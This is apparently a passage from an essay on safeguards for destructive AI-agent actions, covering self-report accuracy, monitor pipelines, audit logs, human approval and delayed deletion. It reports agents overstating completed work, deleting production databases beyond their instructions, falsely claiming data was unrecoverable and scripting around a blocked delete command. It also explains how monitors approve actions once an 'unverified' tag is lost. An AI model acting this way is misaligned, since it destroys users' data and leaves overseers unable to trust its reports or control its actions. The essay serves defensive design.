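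All these results come from constructed tasks. For ordinary use, Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes in which the agent failed to do what the developer wanted. This figure doesn't measure how often agents' reports were false overall, because it excludes everything that went well.

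### Agents compared with human signers

Agents' reports don't look clearly less accurate than those of the trainee physicians and surgical teams, whose records often failed to match the recordings. The studies of those groups measured different things from OverclaimBench, so their results can't be ranked against it. Still, people who trust a signed form more because a human signed it probably trust it too much.

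Agents may make false claims because they learned in training that reports of success earn more reward than reports of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. They also suggest that training tasks may have been short enough for models to do everything they reported, so the models never learned the difference between finishing the work and claiming to have finished it.

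A false declaration also takes an agent almost no effort. Claude Opus 5 would have had to make more tool calls and process thousands of lines of code to read the last 46 files of the payments service, but it needed only one sentence to claim that it had read them. A track inspector can similarly sign the form without walking the track, but can lose their job over it. Training that rewards confessions is one attempt to give models an incentive to be honest.

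In a human team, the person who signs is often not the one who did the work, which causes errors but can also expose them. An agent working alone uses the same model and the same text to decide what to check, interpret the result, act on it and write the declaration. If it mistakes a live folder for a copy, it will probably make the same mistake in all four steps. The declaration then repeats the agent's belief without independently checking it.

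An agent's report can usually be checked against a transcript of what it did. In OverclaimBench, ordinary code determined which files each agent had opened, without a model as judge. Before a release, a harness could do the same, replacing the agent's "I read all 221 files" with "175 of 221" and holding the release until the agent had opened the rest. For the flight booking, it could refuse to create a calendar event until a page with the reservation number had appeared in the tool results. Such checks take little compute and can run on every declaration, provided that the agent can't alter the transcript.

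Asking another language model to judge from the transcript whether the task succeeded works less well. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service conversations, with several sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, which false successes contain.

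A count of opened files also can't show what the agent understood. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 honestly reported which parts it had read in full and which it had only searched. It had opened the file with the disabled fraud alarm but didn't mention the alarm.

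## When the independent check is not independent

A verified-precondition gate is only as reliable as the source it uses in place of the agent's word. A monitoring model may approve a deletion after reading a note that the owner agreed, even though the note originated as the agent's own guess. Two checkers may make the same mistake, and a person may click "approve" without reading. In each case, the gate is closer to an attestation gate than to the verified-precondition gate it appears to be.

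### How a claim loses the word "unverified"

In many systems, one agent proposes an action, other models condense its notes, and a monitor model reads the result and decides whether to allow the action. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when a warning is lost before it reaches the monitor.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. The monitor saw each action with four different notes:

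- no claim about authorisation
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

Removing the warning from the unverified claim, which left only "this action is authorized", raised Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Both models approved this bare claim about as often as the one marked "VERIFIED".

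Other monitors approved actions despite the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when the note made no claim and 99% when it contained a claim marked as unverified. An agent could get past that monitor just by asserting that it had permission.

The warning can be lost by accident. Hu had five models compress notes for storage, and they lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of the notes. In a full pipeline, one model summarised the proposal, another compressed the summary, and a third acted as the monitor and decided whether to approve the action. The monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning was intact.

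A better summariser helped only a little. It kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to put the authorisation first and the warning last, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

Telling the monitor to reject unverified claims worked for two of the Qwen models, but it made a smaller one more sensitive to the missing warning and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests. The warning had a similar drawback. In the pipeline test, Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 harmless requests when the warning was intact, so its low approval rate for risky actions came from refusing everything.

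These are mostly small, old models, and newer monitors may read such notes better, but no monitor can recover a warning that an earlier model deleted.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. Models could then rewrite the prose freely, while ordinary code copied the status unchanged and the gate read it directly. Hu did not build such a system, and it would fail if the agent could set the status itself, as it may be able to do with the bank's log_verification call.

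### Hiding the agent's prose from the checker

A designer can also hide the agent's prose from the checker entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model, the classifier, handles many of the approvals that Claude Code would otherwise request from the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls.

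Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. Letting the classifier read the agent's messages and the tool results also made it do worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

In those early tests, the full system wrongly blocked fewer than one in 200 ordinary tool calls. It missed about one in six of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, though Anthropic had only 52 of these to test.

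Hiding the tool results deprives the classifier of useful evidence. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent's account. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

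Delegation can also put the agent's prose back into what the classifier reads. When an agent gives a task to a subagent, its instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything the subagent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request.

### Who writes the record

A gate that searches the transcript for a backup check relies on the harness instead of the agent. That is much better, but the harness can leave things out of the transcript, and there is usually no second record to compare it with.

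*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in each one, only the harness wrote the record. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for one call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor looking for attempted deletions wouldn't find them. Of the 365 unaltered records examined, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

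A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it, so that later edits become visible, but it doesn't show whether the entries were accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness, then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had edited the records after the harness wrote them.

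Careful reading didn't reliably detect altered records either. In a test using 115 records, each altered in one place, the model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%.

Keeping a second record worked far better. The test environment kept its own log of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

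*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a second source is necessary. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every external email. In one history, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether every email was approved. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would be valid in both cases. The mail gateway's log would show the third email, because the agent can't send email without going through the gateway.

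Zhao also shows why a system separate from the agent needs to record approvals. In an invented case, an agent emails a document to a press address after its own chat interface logs a confirmation. The firm's policy requires the server that issues permissions to have a record of someone approving that recipient and that attachment. The server has no such record, so the email breaks the policy despite the logged confirmation.

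I think this objection matters less to a company gating its own agent than to an outside auditor. The company can inspect its harness and normally has no reason to make it produce false records. The risk grows if the agent can edit the log, as a coding agent might be able to if the file is on the machine where it runs commands. The gate can avoid the transcript's gaps by querying the backup service directly.

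### Two nurses and one calculation

A designer who worries that one checker might be wrong may add another. Hospitals have done this for decades by having two nurses check a dose before giving it to a child. In an independent check, the second nurse works without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

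Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a paediatric hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent double-check for 36 (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

The required double-checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

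When the policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 26% of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses who choose to check may pay more attention than nurses following a rule. The nurses may also have chosen different kinds of doses to check, so the double-check itself might not explain the whole difference.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes paediatric units where the rules required two signatures. The researchers called the second check "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and some thought a second check was pointless for familiar medicines. One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

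A software gate can prime its second checker just as easily. If it sends another agent the message "the backup is number 4471, please confirm", that agent will probably look up 4471 and find that it exists. The gate should send only the name of the database and let the second agent find the backup. If the two agents return different backups, at least one is wrong.

### Models that make the same mistakes

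Two checkers that work separately can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

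effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, that gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Competing companies made the models, but asking all three provided less evidence than asking two independent judges would have.

Suppose a gate uses two models, and each approves 10% of bad deletions. If their errors were independent, both would approve 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.56, both approve 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%. The second model then stops fewer than half of the bad deletions that got past the first.

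Other studies also found that models make similar errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors.

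A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A model can also be too lenient when it checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering medical questions about images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though each model judged in a fresh conversation and wasn't told who had written the answer.

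A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

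Most of these results concern judgements or exam questions, which are harder than looking up a backup. When a program can look up the fact, the best second check is usually of a different kind. A test restore can reveal problems that a model reading the backup's description would not detect. Two programs that both read the backup service's "completed" label amount to one check, because if the label is wrong, both will be wrong.

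### When only a person can answer

Some preconditions, such as whether the user wants to lose a folder of photos, aren't recorded in any system. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

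Models seem to be poor at a related kind of judgement. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers against 1,912 concerns people had raised about instruction files for agents. The reviewers found 5% to 7% of the concerns about checkable matters, such as outdated facts, but the best reviewer found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all.

A person therefore has to review the action, and may approve it out of habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, since most commands are safe. Anthropic also tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked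 89% of the same commands.

If the testers approved safe commands 97% of the time, the rate at which users approve prompts in general, the likelihood ratio of an approval was 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.1. Late in a long session it was about 1.02, so an approval was almost no evidence that the command was safe. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier.

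Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some participants may have wanted the actions they approved. For instance, 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

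Yan found that people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions overall than people who were asked to approve every action. The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them.

People also can't judge an effect that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows the script to run without seeing its contents in the prompt.

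Better permission prompts do help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The researchers designed a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction and adds that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This information comes from a separate monitor that tracks the files, never from the agent's own account.

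They tested several prompts on 80 volunteers. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the forbidden actions and 92% of the legitimate ones. With the new prompt, they approved 24% and 86%. Legitimate actions were therefore about 3.6 times as likely to be approved as forbidden ones, up from 1.7, though the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts as the new prompt cut approvals of forbidden actions to 32.5%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Half of the requests were forbidden, which probably made people more alert than they would be at work.

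Asking fewer, larger questions might also help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or extra confirmation if it can't.

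### A test of independence

A designer can test any evidence that a gate relies on by asking three questions:

1. Who produces it? If the agent does, or if someone produces it by repeating the agent's claim, the gate still relies on the agent's word.
2. Who can alter it before it reaches the gate? This includes any model that summarises it. It should also include anyone who can put pressure on the producer, as Gujarat's plants could when they chose and paid their own auditors.
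3. Would it look different if nobody had done the check? If not, its likelihood ratio is 1, whoever produced it.

Here is how the questions apply to evidence that a database has a restorable backup:

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can alter it | Different if the check was skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement, passed on in a summary | The agent | The agent and every model that rewrites it | Often not |
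| A lookup in the transcript | The harness | The harness, and the agent if it can edit the log | Yes, but a careless lookup may appear the same as a good one |
| A second model's approval, based on the agent's report | The second model | The agent, by changing its report | Often not |
| A user's click on "approve" | The user | The agent, if it words the question | Often not, if the user approves by habit |
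| The result of a test restore | A separate program | Whoever controls that program | Yes |

The designer can answer the third question by experiment. In a test environment, they can delete the backup, replace it with an empty file, or swap in a backup of another database, and see whether the gate still opens. They should also try leaving the backup intact and telling the agent to skip the check.

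*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that designers should test a checker model on the errors made by the agent it checks, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the agent's. A designer could start with the agent's past failures. For the deletion through the junctions, that would mean rebuilding the folder with its 614 junctions and running the same cleanup script against the gate.

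## Making actions reversible, and six safeguards compared on one deletion

A gate in front of a deletion has to be nearly perfect only because the deletion is permanent. If the service kept the data for two more days, a wrong deletion would usually cause some downtime instead of the loss of the whole database. The alternative to all three views is therefore to worry less about what the agent declares and to make its actions reversible.

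For databases, engineers mostly rely on four measures:

- With delayed deletion, the service marks data as deleted but destroys it only after a waiting period.
- A separate backup is a copy that the deletion can't reach, for example in another company's storage.
- Deletion protection is a setting that makes the service refuse to delete something until someone turns the setting off.
- A narrow credential lets the agent do its own job and little else. It doesn't make a deletion reversible, but it can stop the agent from starting one.

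*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, by Abdelwahab, describes how Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, delays deletion. Deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) through the dashboard schedules its destruction for 48 hours later, and the system emails the administrators. If one of them cancels the deletion, the system restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data.

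The published code also contains a branch that deletes the volume at once if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if details such as the user's identity are missing. It would be safer to delay the deletion whenever something is missing.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder had Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, working in the staging environment, a test version of the software. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what followed.

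The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It looked for an API token (a key that lets software give commands to a service) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deleting volumes too. The agent sent one command, which deleted the volume with the live database in nine seconds.

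The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored volume backups in the same volume. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete them. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This admission is also a self-report, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text doesn't show that a model understands what it did. There is better evidence for the token and the command, because Railway's account describes both.

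If the agent did believe it was deleting a staging volume, it would probably have answered an attestation gate with a confident "yes, staging only". Crane's project already had written rules against destructive commands, and they didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway recovered the data by Monday 27 April, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. PocketOS had used the three-month-old backup to keep running over the weekend, and some later coverage, such as Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, mistakenly gives that backup as the final outcome.

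In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway says that it keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer and that the agent's command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway doesn't say which copy it used.

The 48-hour delay already existed, but only for deletions made through the dashboard. The agent had called an older part of Railway's API, which deleted immediately. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command, according to the thread *Postgress volume lost*, where the customer posted as antjanlaban. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery.

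After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Crane had complained that every token could do everything. Railway replied that some tokens were limited to one project or one environment, but conceded that its process for creating tokens made it easy to get more access than the work required. A token limited in this way might not have prevented the deletion, though, because managing the live site's domains presumably requires access to the live environment. The token would also have had to be limited by type of action.

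### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so the data could not be recovered. That was false, and Fortune reports that Lemkin restored the data manually. Both accounts depend on Lemkin, but other evidence supports them. The Stack, which was sceptical of the affair and doubted that the app counted as "production", found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive also said users could restore a project with one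 click.

SaaStr's claim that the agent lied is less certain. By SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer. Either way, this false attestation was about the recovery rather than the deletion, and it could have done nearly as much harm if Lemkin had believed it and given up. Before an accident happens, an owner should find out what they can restore from someone other than the agent.

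Replit responded by separating the development database, which the agent can edit, from the production one. It also now keeps a continuous history of the production database, for seven days by default, and the owner can restore it to any second in that period. But when the owner publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes, including deleted tables, from the development database to the production one. An agent that deletes a table in development can therefore still cause its deletion from production.

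### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. In February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had switched laptops and left the file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates.

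Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old state file across. Grigorev (2026) explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent unpacked that file into the working folder unnoticed. The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one at a time, which seemed sensible, so Grigorev let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the live system, so the command destroyed the course platform, its database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups.

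Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, approved this deletion. He says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he "wasn't aware the state had been swapped." The command "terraform destroy" looked the same whichever state file was in the folder, but an approval request listing the resources to be deleted would have given him a good chance to catch the mistake.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had kept a copy that customers couldn't see, and it restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had to buy a better support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to the monthly bill.

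Grigorev then turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that neither the database nor Terraform controls. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup can be restored, though one query can't show that all the data is intact. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands.

Deletion protection is the weakest of these changes, since anyone with the right permissions, including an agent, can switch it off. Grigorev told Rootly about a coding agent that was blocked from using a common delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is secondhand, but it explains why Grigorev thinks keeping the agent away from production matters more than blocking particular commands. Removing a command altogether, as Prisma did with database resets in version 6.5,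 helps somewhat.

The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were lucky that their providers had copies the owners didn't know about. It would be unwise to rely on this, because owners may be more likely to write about accidents that end well, so such recoveries may be rarer than they seem. A separate backup is more dependable. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a large Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), copies in several regions of the same cloud didn't help, but a backup with another company saved the data.

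### What a recycle bin can't hold

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

By this standard, neither PocketOS's deletion nor DataTalks.Club's was reversible, because both needed their provider's help to undo it. PocketOS also failed the last requirement, because the database was recovered too late to help the people who had stood at a rental counter on Saturday.

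Many of an agent's actions can't meet that last requirement. A mail program can hold an email for a minute before sending it, but once the recipient has read it, deleting it changes little. A refund returns the money from a mistaken purchase, perhaps minus a fee, while a payment to a fraudster usually can't be recovered. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can replace it, but nobody can replace a patient's medical history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that few systems can undo their own decisions and even fewer can undo effects on the outside world, such as payments.

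For these actions, a delay helps only if it comes before the action takes effect and someone or something uses the time to check the action. A delay therefore doesn't remove the need to choose between gates.

Restoring data can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had a second writer change another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not remove it when they overlapped. Replit's restore also replaces the live data, and the owner can't get the replaced data back afterwards. Reversing a wrong deletion can destroy more good work the longer the deletion goes unnoticed.

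Could a designer simply forbid whatever can't be undone? Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried something close to this. Their gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the agent's proposed action. It gives each step a score from 0 (can't be undone) to 1 (fully reversible), and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

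The gate blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose undoing a booking takes two steps, one scoring 1.0 and the other 0.7 because of a cancellation fee. The booking scores 0.7, so the gate blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service with six models. Four of the six did better on the airline tasks, where average success rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points. But success improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting, and the stronger models often did worse. The strongest model's success rate fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 on shop tasks. Customer-service agents often have to take actions that are hard to reverse, and a capable agent probably gets most of them right, so refusals lower its success rate more. The test measured completed tasks, not harm, so the gate may have prevented some costly mistakes that the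 scores don't reflect.

### Six safeguards on one deletion

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database that it believes is an old test copy. The owner could put any of six safeguards in the way:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What gets past it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | An agent that admits it hasn't checked | False declarations, whether the agent is lying or mistaken | Almost nothing |
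| Cited evidence | An agent that has no backup to name | An invented ID if nobody looks it up, or a real backup of another database | A lookup by the agent |
| Audited declaration | Skipped checks, if the prospect of a penalty changes the agent's behaviour | Honest mistakes, and any deletion that happens before the audit | Auditing, and a penalty that works on a model |
| Checked precondition | A missing backup or the wrong database, whatever the agent believes | Any fact that the designer left out of the test | Building the test, and false blocks |
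| Human approval | A deletion that the owner doesn't want, if the request shows what will go | Approval by habit, or a person who shares the agent's mistake | Time and attention |
| Delayed deletion | Any wrong deletion that someone notices in time | Mistakes noticed too late | Storage, and downtime until the data is back |

An audit also depends on how the agent deleted the data. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies one accountability scheme to nine real incidents. The scheme could have identified the Replit deletion as a violation if Replit had marked the database tool as destructive and recorded its use. In another case, an agent deleted a user's emails after apparently losing the instruction to wait for approval. If it used a general shell command, the scheme could have flagged the unapproved command but not the deleted emails.

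Human approval takes a lot of people's time because they have to review harmless actions as well. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent sessions against a gate that requires approval for anything hard to undo. It would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per session. At that rate, an operator with 500 sessions a day would face nearly 800 prompts, and people become more likely to approve dangerous commands as the prompts pile up.

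A delay needs little of the owner's attention until something goes wrong, but it can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer posting as meirelon saw a deleted volume still on the list, assumed the deletion had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent might do the same, or look for a more forceful command. The service should report that it has scheduled the deletion and when it will erase the data.

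A 48-hour window can also expire before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a database on Friday afternoon and nobody opens it over the weekend, the data is gone by Monday. Two days was plenty for PocketOS, whose customers needed their bookings on Saturday morning. A database used for monthly payroll would need a window of at least a month.

All six safeguards fail if the agent can bypass them. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway's API, so a gate in Railway's separate server for agents would not have stopped it. The safest place for any of these safeguards is the service that carries out the deletion, because every deletion request has to go through it.

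### What each safeguard would save

The invented example from the first section, in which the agent skips the check before 100 of 1,000 deletions, also allows a rough comparison in money. Suppose five of those 100 would destroy live data, at a cost of $500,000 each, and the other 995 deletions are harmless. With no safeguard, the expected loss is 5 × $500,000, or $2.5 million.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Wrong deletions that go ahead | Expected loss |
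|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | $2,500,000 |
| Bare flag | The agent declares falsely in 80% of cases where it skipped the check | 4 | $2,000,000 |
| Bare flag that prompts checks | As above, but the flag also halves skipped checks | 2 | $1,000,000 |
| Audited declaration | Audits cut false declarations from 80 to 8 | 0.4 | $200,000 |
| Checked precondition | The test misses 2% of wrong deletions | 0.1 | $50,000, plus false blocks |
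| Human approval | People refuse 13.6% of wrong deletions | 4.3 | $2,160,000 |
| Delayed deletion | Someone notices 90% in time, and each recovery costs $20,000 | 5, of which 4.5 are recovered | $340,000 |

The table leaves out cited evidence, which performs about as well as the flag unless someone looks up the ID.

The figure for human approval uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's paid testers, who were judging dangerous commands in general. With the more informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved 24% of forbidden actions. At that rate, the loss here would be $600,000. But people also refused 14% of legitimate actions, which would block about 139 harmless deletions here.

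So the flag is worth $500,000 even if it doesn't change how often the agent checks, because the agent sometimes admits that it hasn't checked. If the flag also halves skipped checks, it is worth $1.5 million. Even then, the test leaves only a twentieth as much loss as the flag does.

Several changes to the assumptions could reverse that ranking, some more plausibly than others.

The most likely problem is a test that checks the wrong thing. The loss with the test is $2.5 million times the share of wrong deletions it misses, so a test that misses 40% of them does no better than the flag that prompts checks. A test could easily miss that many if it confirms that a backup exists when the usual mistake is deleting the wrong database. PocketOS had a backup, but it was three months old.

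False blocks could also bring the test's total cost up to $1 million, but only if each one were very expensive. If the test blocks 1% of the 995 harmless deletions and each block costs $100 of an engineer's time, they add about $1,000. Each would have to cost about $95,000 for the total to reach $1 million, or about $1,900 if the test blocked half of all harmless deletions. A block could cost that much if it stopped urgent work, such as clearing space on a full server.

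The flag would have to prevent 97.5% of skipped checks to match the test's $50,000, and no experiment described here shows an effect nearly that large.

The example also favours the flag by assuming that a completed check always reveals the danger. Suppose the agent also checks two live databases badly and concludes they are test copies. It then sincerely declares that it has checked, and the flag allows both deletions, causing another $1 million of damage. A test that still misses only 2% of live databases would add $20,000 of damage on average.

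Finally, the test may not be worth its cost when the stakes are low. Suppose building and running it costs $25,000, including false blocks. The flag that prompts checks lets through two wrong deletions and the test 0.1, so the test pays for itself only if a wrong deletion costs more than about $13,000 (25,000 ÷ 1.9). A flag is good enough for scratch data that anyone can regenerate in an afternoon.

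With the figures in the table, delayed deletion cuts the average cost of a wrong deletion from $500,000 to $68,000. The test is still worth building even at $68,000 per wrong deletion, and together the two leave an expected loss of about $6,800, plus the cost of the test. Adding the flag that prompts checks would save at most about another $4,100 per 1,000 deletions. But if the owner notices nearly every mistake and can undo it for a few hundred dollars, the delay alone may be enough, and the test would cost more than it saves.
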